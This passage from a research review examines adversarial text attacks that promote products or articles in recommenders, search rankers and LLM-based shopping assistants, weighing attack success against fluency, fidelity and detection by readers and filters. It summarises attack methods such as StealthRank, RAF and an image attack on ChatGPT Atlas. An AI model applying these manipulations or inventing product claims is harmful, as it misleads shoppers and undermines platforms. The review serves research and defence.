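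The new title also reads better than the old one. But it adds two claims, "Long-Wearing" and "0.04 oz", that the attack doesn't check against the product. They may well be true, but a similarity threshold limits only how much a title changes, so a false weight would pass as easily as a correct one.

PUDA combines the new titles with fake user histories, which it generates using a local copy of the recommender. The number of fake users is 2% of the number of real users. The table shows the share of users with a target in their top 50.

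| Dataset | Before | Best text-only attack | PUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.032% | 0.032% | 0.093% |
| Goodreads (books) | 0% | 0.066% | 0.066% |
| Steam (games) | 0.084% | 0.127% | 0.164% |

On Goodreads, PUDA only matched PuncAttack, which used no fake users. On beauty products, PUDA had the largest gain, but it created about 800 fake accounts to reach only about 25 more people in a dataset of 40,226 users.

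The paper's table has no row for PUDA's titles alone, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. The paper also plots promotion against the number of fake users, and notes that the targets still appeared in some lists with no fake users. On Goodreads, where the value before the attack was zero, this would suggest that the text had an effect. On beauty products and games, it doesn't show that the titles helped, because the targets already appeared in some lists before any attack.

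Promotion rose on all three datasets as the number of fake users grew, so the fake histories clearly contributed. The paper also lists the eyebrow pencil's titles beside promotion scores and attributes PUDA's higher score to its more informative wording. But those scores match the results with fake histories, so the wording can't be the only cause.

### What fluent rewrites give up

The small-edit attacks usually had to damage a text to promote it, but a capable language model can promote a text without writing badly. The clearest evidence is the comparison between LANCE and plain rewrites by Llama-3.1, because the same base model wrote both. Training for promotion raised perplexity from 74.6 to 79.6 on NAML, still far below that of the original articles, and lowered it by almost five points on NRMS. These changes were negligible, while the average rank was more than 3,400 places better than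 with plain rewrites on each system.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency here. Language models generate predictable text, which gets a low perplexity when another language model scores it, so a perplexity far below that of human journalism doesn't prove that the writing is better. Comparing two outputs of the same model avoids most of this problem. Zhao and colleagues used the predictability of generated text to build a detector, which a later section discusses.

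The same comparison gives only weak evidence that attacks which preserve fluency lose fidelity to the original text instead. When the rewriting model was trained for promotion, BERTScore fell from 0.660 to 0.649 and ROUGE-L from 0.350 to 0.328 on NAML, but both rose slightly on NRMS. Rewriting itself reduced similarity more, since even the plain rewrites had BERTScores between 0.64 and 0.70, and an unchanged text would score 1. A seller who has already decided to have a model rewrite a listing may therefore lose little more similarity by asking for promotion as well.

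These measures can't show whether a rewrite is true. For example, adding "quad-milled" to an otherwise faithful description lowers its BERTScore very little. None of the four attack studies counted false claims. The evidence that rewriting attacks introduce them consists of examples, such as the soap and the book with the wrong main character, and nobody has measured how common these are.

It is also uncertain whether promotion causes the invention. *RecoReward* (2026), which is not a study of attacks, compares descriptions of four shopping live streams by five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Some descriptions named collectors or investors as the intended audience without direct evidence in the stream, and others added product details that the input didn't support. Because the researchers chose the examples by hand, the examples don't give an error rate, but they show that recent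 models can invent details without being told to promote anything.

An attack can still make the problem worse in two ways. Imitating another product can introduce false claims, as with the soap. Selecting rewrites by rank also favours invented details whenever they suit more users than the truth does. To measure this, researchers could have one model rewrite the same listings with and without a promotion goal, then check every claim against the product's specifications. Comparing the number of false claims per listing would show how much accuracy is lost in gaining the extra exposure, which the current similarity scores can't show.

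### Does invented content matter to the attacker?

Oh and colleagues argue that invented content is "less relevant" in an attack because the attacker mainly wants to promote the item. This is correct if the attacker's goal is rank. But sellers want rank because it leads to sales, and a buyer whose item doesn't match its description may return it, leave a bad review or complain to the platform.

Suppose a seller earns $5 on each item a customer keeps and loses $10 on each return. With 1,000 sales and a return rate of 5%, the profit is $4,250. An attack that doubles sales would leave the seller better off unless the return rate rose above about 19%. By this calculation, Oh and colleagues would be right about many false claims. Few people would return a cheap soap because it was falsely described as milled four times, but a wrong claim about which phone a charger fits could easily push returns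 past 19%.

The calculation leaves out moderation. If the platform removes the listing, the seller loses the ordinary sales as well as the extra ones, so even a small chance of removal can outweigh the gain for an established seller. A seller who can open a new account the next day has much less to lose. The attack studies contain no data on returns, complaints or removals, so the size of these costs is unknown.

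The incentive also depends on what the attacker sells. A news publisher paid by page views has already earned its money when the reader discovers that the headline exaggerated. The claim that invented details matter little is therefore more plausible for publishers than for shops, at least until readers or the platform lose trust in the source.

Oh and colleagues suggest keyword-based writing to reduce invented claims. It makes the model keep certain words from the original, but it doesn't stop the model from adding false statements between them. On electronics, where the specifications matter most, it also gave the targets a worse average rank than the original text did.

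ATR and LANCE were both tested on recommenders whose parameters stayed fixed, so the tests could not show whether retraining might weaken the attacks. If a platform retrains its recommender on ratings and purchases, the training data would eventually reflect the reactions of disappointed buyers. HybridMF, for example, predicts ratings, so a run of one-star reviews could undo the promotion gained from the new description.

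## Experiments on search ranking, shopping assistants and live services

Search engines and recommender systems both rank many texts for a few places, so one text can rise only if others fall. But a searcher states what they want. If someone types "waterproof hiking boots", anyone can check whether a listing offers them. A recommender has to infer what a user wants from their history, so its results are harder to check.

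For a query q and a document d with score f(q, d), the document's place in the results is

rank(q, d) = 1 + (number of documents whose score for q is higher than f(q, d))

and the attacker wants this number to be at most k, often ten. In these experiments, everyone who types the same query gets the same list, so one text doesn't have to suit thousands of users with different tastes.

Many ranking attacks add a phrase or a sentence without changing the original text, so overlap with the original stays high almost regardless of what the attacker adds. Measures of the new text's fluency are more informative in these cases.

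### Limiting the number of changed words

*PRADA* (2022) brought the small-edit attack to search. It replaces up to 20 important words in a document with near neighbours in an embedding space, using a local copy of the ranker to identify the important words. *Led to Mislead*, an undated manuscript by Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, tested the attack on a newer ranker and found that it achieved little, even though 20 words is a generous limit for a short passage. Of the documents that started between 51st and 100th place, 1.2% reached the top ten. Documents that started at the bottom of a list of 1,000 gained 75 places on average, but none reached the top 50.

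Song, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TRAttack*, looked for texts that rank highly for many queries at once, which is closer to the recommender problem. Their attack first adds a sentence to the original text and then replaces words only in that sentence. For each query, a text scores 1 if it ranks first among 100 candidates, 0.99 if it ranks second and so on, and its final score is the average over the queries.

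They also varied the number of words the attack could replace while keeping the ranker and dataset the same, which most recommender studies don't do. The table gives their scores as an average rank, assuming that the text was always among the 100 candidates. Perplexity and cosine similarity cover only the added sentence.

| Replaceable words, compared with the full attack | Score | Average place | Perplexity | Cosine similarity |
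|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.834 | 18th | 1,159 | 0.902 |
| 1 fewer | 0.792 | 22nd | 836 | 0.915 |
| 2 fewer | 0.748 | 26th | 691 | 0.925 |
| 3 fewer | 0.714 | 30th | 557 | 0.928 |
| 4 fewer | 0.667 | 34th | 496 | 0.940 |

Each tighter limit lowered attack success and improved both quality measures, as expected from the formal argument. The first step hurt the attacker least, cutting perplexity by 28% and the score by only 5%. The curve may understate what an attacker could do under the tighter limits, because the attack also used fewer queries there (88 with four fewer words, compared with 141 for the full attack) and could have used the remaining queries to search longer.

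In another test, Song and colleagues raised the number of candidate replacements per word from 6 to 48. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.84 and perplexity from 868 to 1,233, while cosine similarity stayed at about 0.90. The extra promotion therefore came with a loss of fluency that cosine similarity did not reflect.

### Barring the added text from answering the query

A search engine is working correctly when it ranks a page higher because the page's owner has added the answer to a common question. To exclude such cases, *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, a 2025 conference paper by Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues, sets a limit called indirect relevance, under which an added sentence must not answer the query, explicitly or implicitly. The sentence must also fit the document and improve its rank.

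This limit on meaning stops the text from becoming more useful to the searcher, so any gain in rank is undeserved. Most other limits keep the text close to the original. Recommenders have no query to answer, so this limit has no direct equivalent for them.

The limit is hard to enforce, though. Khosrojerdi and colleagues instruct a language model to follow it, but their results don't show how many sentences met it. Bigdeli and colleagues use the same method to build training data. They describe a coherence check that requires each sentence to include at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked documents. This check favours keyword stuffing and can't detect whether a sentence contains an answer.

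One example is hard to distinguish from a legitimate edit. For a query about learning to fill out an income tax return, the attack took a document about employee expenses and added a sentence saying that the process involves reviewing each section carefully for accuracy. The document rose from 72nd to 4th place. The added sentence is true and on topic, and arguably answers a small part of the question.

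With the best sentence for each document, 62% of those that started between 51st and 100th place reached the top ten, and mean perplexity rose from 37.3 to 42.4. Documents that started at the very bottom succeeded less often and lost more fluency, with 29% reaching the top ten and perplexity rising from 51.4 to 67.4.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues also built a stricter version of their dataset by keeping only the documents that their own method had moved into the top ten. This selection guarantees the result they report for that version, which is that 100% of the first group is in the top ten, compared with 88% for EMPRA, an earlier attack that also adds sentences. On separate test queries, the attack that Bigdeli and colleagues trained on this data reached 44.5%, and EMPRA reached 43.5%.

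### Fluent attacks that also rank higher

Bigdeli and colleagues compare several ways of changing a document, including their trained attack, CRAFT. The second column of the table gives the share of documents originally ranked 51 to 100 that reached the top ten. Acceptability is a classifier's score for how well formed the text is.

| Attack | Reached the top ten | Perplexity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
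| None (original text) | – | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA (replaces words) | 1.2% | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT (adds trigger words) | 12.9% | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT (adds trigger words with a fluency limit) | 1.4% | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM (adds a sentence) | 32.1% | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| AttChain (rewrites in steps) | 34.5% | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| EMPRA (adds sentences) | 43.5% | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT, best version (adds a sentence) | 44.5% | 42.5 | 0.8 |

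The two trigger-word attacks are consistent with a trade-off between fluency and attack success. PAT's text is much more fluent than Brittle-BERT's but promotes far fewer documents, although PAT also adds only about half as many tokens. A detector based on the acceptability classifier passed 4% of Brittle-BERT's documents.

Attacks that add whole sentences beat both older methods on promotion and fluency. A sentence can introduce the query's subject without breaking any grammar, whereas a swapped word has to replace something already there. The newer attacks still trade promotion against fluency, but they achieve more promotion at the same level of fluency.

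Perplexity does not capture some of the remaining loss of text quality. EMPRA's documents have lower perplexity than the originals but nearly twice as many grammar errors, and a spam filter based on word use flagged them more often than it flagged CRAFT's.

### Unreadable and fluent text in product lists

A shopping assistant built on a language model typically ranks a short list of products it is given. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on lists of eight or ten products. Their attack adds text to one product's description, and its objective has separate weights for rank, fluency and avoiding overtly promotional words.

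The experiment compared the attack with STS, a gradient-based search that produces unreadable strings, and TAP, in which a language model drafts and revises fluent text. For lists of ten products, the table gives the product's average rank, the perplexity of the added text and the share of texts that contain a flagged promotional word.

| Ranking model | StealthRank | TAP (fluent) | STS (unreadable) |
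|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5, 76, 43% | 4.0, 35, 73% | 3.5, 2,449, 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5, 110, 13% | 4.3, 20, 60% | 5.4, 21,956, 10% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.1, 58, 20% | 2.1, 20, 63% | 4.5, 16,713, 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5, 51, 10% | 2.4, 14, 63% | 5.8, 142,747, 30% |

STS had no fluency constraint, so it could have chosen any text that the other two methods produced. It still had the worst average rank on three of the four models, which means that its search was weak. The result doesn't show that attackers can keep their text fluent without reducing attack success.

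A perplexity filter would easily separate the STS strings from normal copy, and a word filter would flag most of TAP's text. StealthRank does fairly well on both measures, but Tang and colleagues did not test it against working detectors. Several of their examples also contain doubled words and broken phrases that a shopper would notice.

One test varied the attack's weights, using coffee machines and one ranking model. The full attack reached an average rank of 1.2 with a perplexity of 72, and 6% of its successful texts contained flagged words. With more weight on fluency and none on avoiding those words, the average rank was 1.1 and perplexity fell to 59, but 88% of the successful texts contained flagged words. The difference in rank is well within the reported spread. In this test, avoiding sales language made the texts somewhat less fluent and had little or no effect on rank.

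### A retest with shuffled lists

In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, which shares an author with *StealthRank*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) shuffled the product order and repeated each test ten times. They calculated, rather than measured, an average of 5.5th place in a list of ten for a product with no attack. Across three product categories and the same four models, products promoted with StealthRank averaged about 5.7 and those promoted with STS about 6.2, so neither attack helped. With the researchers' own attack, RAF, the average was about 3.7.

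The two papers disagree about why the earlier figures were better. Xing and colleagues say the original test always put the target product last, while Tang and colleagues say they placed it at random in the evaluation. Selection could also explain part of the gap. Tang and colleagues kept the text with the best ranking outcome after each round, and picking the best of many results makes an attack look stronger than it would be on a new list. In one example from the retest, StealthRank's text for a book put it 7th at the start, 1st after 299 steps and 9th after 999.

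Perplexity isn't comparable between the papers either. Tang and colleagues measured only the added text, while Xing and colleagues measured it together with the product description. The description's normal wording lowered the score, so the unreadable STS text scored between 26 and 240, compared with thousands in the earlier paper by Tang and colleagues. A platform that checks whole listings would also get lower scores for unreadable text.

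Xing and colleagues then removed parts of RAF's objective on one model:

| Objective | Average place | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and fluency | 3.7 | 14 |
| Rank only | 5.0 | 75 |
| Fluency only | 5.8 | 13 |

Removing the fluency term made the promotion worse. This again suggests a weak search, and Xing and colleagues found that it had difficulty converging without the fluency term. The fluency-only row is a useful control because it shows that adding ordinary copy didn't promote the product by itself.

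RAF still shows a trade-off in individual cases. Sometimes it wrote a natural continuation of a camera's description that had no effect on rank. At other times it used stock phrases, giving different coffee machines nearly the same text. Each listing might pass alone, but a platform that compares listings could spot the repetition. The objective also doesn't measure factual accuracy. For one book, RAF added a claim that the book had won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction.

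### Tests on commercial services

Song and colleagues at Tencent tested TRAttack on the text retrieval interfaces that Tencent Cloud and Baidu Cloud sold to other companies. They attacked ten texts on each in November 2021. The average score rose from 0.37 to 0.56 on Tencent's service and from 0.41 to 0.66 on Baidu's. Under the same assumption as before, these scores correspond to a rise from about 64th to 45th place on Tencent's service and from about 60th to 35th on Baidu's.

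The attack therefore worked on models whose internals the researchers couldn't see, but it needed more than 1,700 queries per text, and ten texts are too few to estimate a typical gain. The added sentences had a cosine similarity of about 0.89 to their originals. In a published example, though, the added question, about classic lines from the series "Friends", turns into a string of wrong and repeated characters, and any reader of Chinese would notice the errors.

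Xing and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to optimise texts for cameras, then tested them on GPT-5.1, a newer commercial model. The average rank was 5.8 for RAF and 6.0 for StealthRank. Both are slightly worse than the 5.5 they expect with no attack, though they describe the result as partial effectiveness. The test gives little evidence about attacks tuned on GPT-5.1 itself.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a successful attack on ChatGPT Atlas that changed an image but no text, so text limits can't prevent this kind of attack. The researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product photo with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that a vision model would represent it like an Apple Watch. The assistant recommended that product as "more premium" than its competitors.

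All three tests used a commercial model, but none put a changed listing on a real marketplace, so no moderator reviewed the text and no shopper had the chance to ignore the result or return the product. On a live site, low click rates could push a promoted item back down, and competing sellers could rewrite their own listings in response. The tests also measured gains at only one stage of the system. A shopping assistant orders only the products that an earlier search step has found, so a text that ranks first in a list of ten may never get into that list on a large site.

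### Marketplace rules and field evidence

Marketplaces already restrict some of these changes. Amazon's 2025 title rules, for example, limit length and repeated words, which blocks the crudest keyword stuffing. These rules don't cover fluent sentences in product descriptions. It is also unclear from the published rules how many sellers break them or how often Amazon enforces them.

Enforcement figures would be hard to interpret even if they were fully available. They count the listings that a platform caught, so a low number could mean that manipulation is rare or that it usually goes unnoticed. The figures also depend on what the platform treats as manipulation. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation, a language model judges whether a text is written to influence an AI ranking system or to describe the item to a person. One sign of manipulation is exaggerated promotional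 claims that don't inform a buyer, a criterion that would also cover a lot of ordinary advertising.

The same edit can inform shoppers and help a product match their searches. A bootmaker who adds "keeps your feet dry on wet trails" may be informing hikers, trying to match a popular search, or both. If the claim is true, readers can't tell which from the text. A false claim is easier to condemn, but checking it requires product information that the listing doesn't contain.

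Sales data wouldn't settle the matter either, because sellers often rewrite a listing at the same time as they change the price, buy advertising or add photos. Sellers who use language models may also differ from others in skill or budget. Removed listings may be missing from the data, which would make rewriting look safer than it is.

A platform could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which listings to rewrite, then recording exposure, sales, returns and complaints. The listings would still compete with each other, though. If a rewritten pair of boots moves from 11th to 10th place and pushes an unchanged pair from 10th to 11th, comparing the two groups' changes in rank gives a difference of two places, although the rewritten pair rose only one. Randomising whole product categories would reduce this error, because most competing boots would then be in the same group. None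 of the experiments above followed a live listing after its text changed.

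## What human readers notice

People can judge a changed listing by comparing it with the old version to see whether the meaning is the same, or by reading it alone to see whether anything looks wrong. A shopper can only read it alone, while a platform that keeps earlier versions can do both.

A rewritten description can be fluent and still change the original's meaning. TextSimu's soap description reads like ordinary sales copy but adds claims that the original doesn't support. A single rating of text quality would hide this difference between fluency and meaning.

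### Did readers find the rewritten listings realistic?

Oh and colleagues showed five evaluators 20 sets of descriptions each. Each set contained the original description, a text by GPT-2 and a rewrite by ATR's free-writing version, with the sources hidden. The evaluators chose the description they found most realistic. They chose ATR's text 32 times and GPT-2's nine times. The paper doesn't give a count for the original, but if the evaluators made one choice per set, they chose it 59 times.

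Oh and colleagues conclude that evaluators preferred ATR's text, and they write in their abstract that people perceive the rewritten descriptions as realistic. The preference holds only against GPT-2, which was a weak competitor because it continued the original description instead of rewriting it. That continuation served as the new description.

ATR probably lost to the original by 59 choices to 32. If the evaluators had been unable to tell the two apart, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the choices as independent, but they came from only five people, so one evaluator with unusual taste could have changed the totals a lot.

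The result doesn't show that ATR's descriptions looked fake, either. An evaluator who believed all three texts still had to pick one, and could have chosen based on small differences in polish. A shopper would see only ATR's version and might find nothing wrong with it. The claim of realism is therefore unproven. To test it, readers would have to see one description at a time and say whether it looks genuine. The study also left out the more fluent in-context version of ATR and didn't test whether the rewrites kept the meaning.

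### Did the rewritten news keep its meaning?

Zhao and colleagues did test whether rewrites preserved meaning, but they used GPT-4o in place of human readers. For each of 100 news articles, they gave the model three candidates in random order: LANCE's rewrite, ATR's rewrite and a random article from the same category. The model had to pick the one that best preserved the meaning of the original. They repeated this five times per article and gave a point to the candidate with the most votes. LANCE had the highest total, which they take as evidence that it is better at preserving meaning.

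The contest compares texts without setting a minimum standard, so it can't show that LANCE preserved the meaning. A rewrite that turns a cautious finding into a promise, like the coffee headline, will easily beat an article about another subject, and will also beat a poor rewrite by ATR. LANCE could win all 100 rounds even if every one of its rewrites changed an important fact.

Even as a comparison with ATR, the test may be biased, because GPT-4o wrote the rewrites used to train LANCE and may favour text that resembles its own. Voting five times evens out random variation in GPT-4o's answers but doesn't remove a bias that affects all five votes. LANCE and ATR had nearly the same BERTScore.

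A better version of the test would add two candidates, a careful copy-edit of the article and a copy with one deliberate factual error. The judge would say whether each candidate kept the meaning, instead of picking a winner. Zhao and colleagues also write that LANCE's natural style makes the attack harder for people to detect, but they base this on automatic scores and report no test with readers.

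### Suspicion and lost meaning are different problems

There are much larger studies of altered reviews. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-changing attacks produced the altered reviews, all of which had fooled a sentiment classifier.

Each participant first read ten reviews one at a time, five altered and five original, and never saw two versions of the same review. They labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. In a separate task, they then saw four other altered reviews beside their originals and rated whether each had kept its original meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

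| Attack | Kept its sentiment label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
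| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

BAE and CLARE preserved meaning worst, but only FGA drew less suspicion. Both use a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, and a word that fits can still reverse the sentence's meaning. Kuleshov's reviews mostly kept their sentiment but looked altered to almost two-thirds of readers. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between suspicion and preserved meaning is only about −0.15, so measuring one is a poor way to estimate the other, though nine averages are a small sample.

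FGA did well on both counts, but the comparison favours it. Dyrmishi and colleagues aimed to spread the texts evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, while FGA and IGA change at most 20%. Larger changes made reviews more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the originals, so FGA's advantage may come partly from changing fewer words.

Two of the headline results also need adjusting. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Participants suspected 60% of the altered reviews, but they also suspected 21% of the unaltered ones. Given an even mix of the two, they would correctly judge whether a review had been altered about 69% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Morris and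 colleagues found for TextFooler in 2020.

Participants also knew what to look for, because the questionnaire began by telling them that a program might have replaced some words. Shoppers get no such warning and would probably notice less, so the 60% figure is a better estimate of what a moderator would catch than of what a customer would.

Participants suspected 87% of the altered reviews they rated as unclear, but only 26% of those they rated as very clear, which is not far above the rate for real reviews. The same people judged both clarity and authenticity, so a reader who disliked a text may have rated it worse on both. Still, the pattern suggests that a fluent rewrite would raise much less suspicion than the clumsy word swaps tested here.

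### People don't write better word swaps

The attacks in these studies might look suspicious only because the algorithms choose words badly. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier themselves. The workers could only replace words, one at a time, and saw how the classifier responded after each attempt.

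In a practice task with no limits on meaning or grammar, the workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. When they had to preserve both, they succeeded on 49% of 170 reviews. The two tasks used different reviews, so the drop is only a rough measure, but it suggests the same trade-off as the experiments with algorithms.

Mozes and colleagues then recruited 120 people to rate the sentiment of the texts and another 120 to rate how natural they were, both on five-point scales. Only 58% of the workers' successful texts kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four algorithms. The workers had tried to follow the rules but often broke them without noticing.

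Among the successful texts that kept their sentiment, naturalness fell by 0.50 points for human-written texts and 0.67 for TextFooler's. For the other three algorithms, it fell by no more than 0.20 or rose slightly. None of the differences between people and algorithms was statistically significant, but fewer than 50 human-written texts remained, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

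An attack can also keep a text's sentiment without keeping its meaning. One review complained about "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which fooled the classifier. Raters still read the review as very negative, because the rest of it was, and they gave it 4.0 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. A product title has no surrounding paragraph to offset a wrong word.

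### How well automatic scores predict readers' judgements

Automatic grammar checkers find fewer problems than people do. Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues said that 41% of altered reviews contained errors that the originals didn't have. LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 18%.

The survey's other grammar results are strange. Participants apparently reported more errors in reviews they took for genuine, and fewer as the attacks changed more words. BERTAttack had the lowest error rate when people read its reviews alone and the highest when they also saw the originals, while CLARE's ranking was the reverse. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that perceived grammar errors don't explain suspicion.

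A simpler explanation is that the analysis reversed the grammar answers. The questionnaire asks whether a text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors, but the paper's tables may count "yes" as an error. If they do, readers suspected 45% of the altered reviews with good grammar and 73% of those with bad grammar, and the strange results all make sense. The raw answers are public, so anyone could check this.

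The grammar checker did better in the study by Mozes and colleagues. When they pooled successful and failed attempts, the five groups ranked in the same order by loss of naturalness as by the share of texts with added errors, from SememePSO (22%) to BAE (92%). The rankings no longer match when only successful texts are counted, which are the only ones a platform would face. In that subset, BAE had one of the smaller losses of naturalness.

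The share of changed words is a poor predictor of how natural an individual text is rated. Its correlation with naturalness was −0.31, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Recommender studies use BERTScore and embedding cosine most, but the main results of these two studies don't include a test of either score against readers' suspicion.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, tried to predict suspicion directly. They collected ratings on a scale because yes-or-no answers hide how much texts differ. For one film review they cite from the 2020 data, one of ten judges thought the original was altered, and seven of ten thought the TextFooler version was. For another review, five of ten thought each version was altered.

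Researchers trained a model on readers' ratings to score new sentences, and showed that attacks could use its scores to produce less suspicious text. A platform could also use these scores to decide which listings a moderator should read first.

Tonni and colleagues also point out that a reader may take a missing letter for a human typo, while a string of odd synonyms looks machine-generated. Dyrmishi and colleagues had left out attacks that change characters because people spot them easily. Both can be right, because readers can notice an error without suspecting manipulation. A misspelt title, for example, may just make the seller look careless.

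### Do attackers need to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers worry too much about hiding changes to the text. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter also needs the victim to understand it, but it doesn't matter if the victim notices stray spaces or misspellings. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the system, keeping the intended message and using few queries ahead of small changes and good writing.

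To imitate such attackers, they built a simple method that damages words and adds distracting ones. It fooled a hate speech classifier on 72% of messages with about 19 queries each, while BERTAttack succeeded on 57% with 139 queries. But on one set of spam emails, it succeeded 1% of the time, though no other method they tried passed about 2%.

The argument applies less well to a product listing than to an abusive message. A seller needs sales as well as rank, so the text also has to persuade shoppers. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they read fluently. Tonni and colleagues give the examples of fake reviews, which must not strike readers as computer-generated, and phishing emails, which still have to look plausible after they pass the spam filter.

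However, a listing can persuade shoppers even if it is detectable. Many honest sellers use language models, so a shopper who thinks a computer wrote the description may buy the product anyway. None of these studies measured whether suspicion stops people from buying. Chen and colleagues' argument is also stronger for text that the recommender processes but shoppers mostly skip, such as the end of a long description.

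Moderators are a different obstacle because they can remove the listing. But if they relied on suspicion alone, they would flag many genuine listings. If 10 listings in 1,000 were manipulated and moderators reacted as the survey participants did, they would flag about six of the manipulated listings and 212 of the genuine ones. Comparing each new text with the previous version would probably help more, since a moderator could see which claims the seller had added and ask for evidence.

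### A study with shoppers

None of the studies above shows readers the same listings at several levels of exposure, which is needed to measure the trade-off using human judgement. A researcher could prepare five versions of the listings for 225 products: the original, a language model's rewrite with no promotion goal, and three rewrites by the same model that raise exposure to two, five and ten times its original level. The rewrite with no promotion goal matters because readers may react to machine writing whether or not it promotes anything.

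About 750 people who buy this kind of product would each read 15 listings, three of each version, and never two versions of the same product. They would first go through all 15 and say which they would consider buying. They would then go through them again and say whether any of the text looked manipulated. This question would come second because mentioning manipulation earlier would make them search for it.

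This would give 2,250 judgements for each version. Detecting a rise in suspicion from 21% to 26% takes about 1,120 independent judgements per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Judgements by the same reader or about the same product aren't independent, so the design doubles that number.

A separate group of 450 readers would each compare ten changed listings with their originals, so each changed version would get five ratings. They would say whether both texts describe the same product and which differences would matter to a buyer. Someone would also have to check the listings' claims against the product specifications. A smaller group of professional moderators could decide which listings they would remove under the platform's rules.

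Some products would never reach ten times their original exposure. If the researcher left them out of the highest level, that level would contain only products that are easy to promote and would look better than it should. The fair comparison uses products that reached every level and separately counts those that didn't.

If suspicion rose with exposure but stayed low for the plain rewrites, sellers could gain more promotion only by making shoppers more suspicious. If suspicion instead stayed flat while the second group found more changed facts as exposure rose, shoppers would be misled without noticing, and the platform would need its record of earlier versions to detect the changes.

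## What automatic detectors catch, and what exposure is left

A marketplace with millions of listings can't pay people to read them all, so programs do most of the checking. Some clean every text before the recommender processes it, and others flag suspicious listings for removal or review. To compare them, we need to know how much of the attacker's extra exposure remains after each is used.

### Correcting titles before ranking

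Zhang and colleagues tested a simple cleaning step on Recformer. They asked GPT-3.5 to correct possible errors in the spelling, grammar and word choice of each attacked title, then ranked the items by their corrected titles. The share of the exposure gain that survives is

surviving share = (exposure after correction − original exposure) / (exposure under attack − original exposure)

For DeepWordBug on sports goods, exposure was 0.282% originally, 1.488% under attack and 0.349% after correction. The surviving share is therefore 0.067/1.206, or about 6%. The same calculation for the other attacks and datasets gives:

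| Attack | Cosine to original (sports) | Gain surviving, sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.702 | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| PuncAttack | 0.857 | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| BertAttack | 0.850 | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| TextFooler | 0.758 | 97% | 65% | 80% |

PuncAttack and BertAttack kept sports titles almost equally close to the originals, but about five times as much of BertAttack's gain survived correction. Similarity to the original therefore didn't predict survival, which probably depends on whether the corrector can recover the original word. For example, "P-eople" has only one likely original, while "joe" is already a correctly spelt word.

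The toy examples from earlier sections show how correction can fail. GPT-3.5 turned "ePople" back into "People", and exposure returned to its original 1.11%. But it changed "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park" to "Surprising Audible Comic Park: Little Inhabitants", which still reached 5.86% of users, compared with 7.02% before correction. TextFooler had renamed a tablet a "Canny Table", and GPT-3.5 changed that to "Canine Table", which kept nearly all of the extra exposure. These last two corrected titles are worse for shoppers than the attacked ones.

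Correction also changes which attack looks strongest. On sports goods, DeepWordBug had the second-highest exposure before correction and the lowest after it.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how the correction affects honest titles, which a platform would also have to process. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how defenses affect honest product listings and web passages that a language model ranks. Paraphrasing or truncating every text pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items out of the top three. Their own detector, which demotes only the texts it flags, pushed out 0.6%.

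Cleaning the text also does little when the attack uses more than text. *VENOMREC* tested two text-cleaning defences on a clothing dataset against its own attack, which also uses fake interactions. Without a defence, the target item reached the top 20 for 73% of users in one setting and 72% in the other. With cleaning, it still reached the top 20 for 64% to 67% of users in the first setting and 68% to 71% in the second.

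### What perplexity filters miss

A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. The platform usually sets the threshold so that the filter flags only a small share of honest text. This works against strings of random-looking characters in ordinary prose, but it works less well on product titles, because honest titles vary widely in perplexity.

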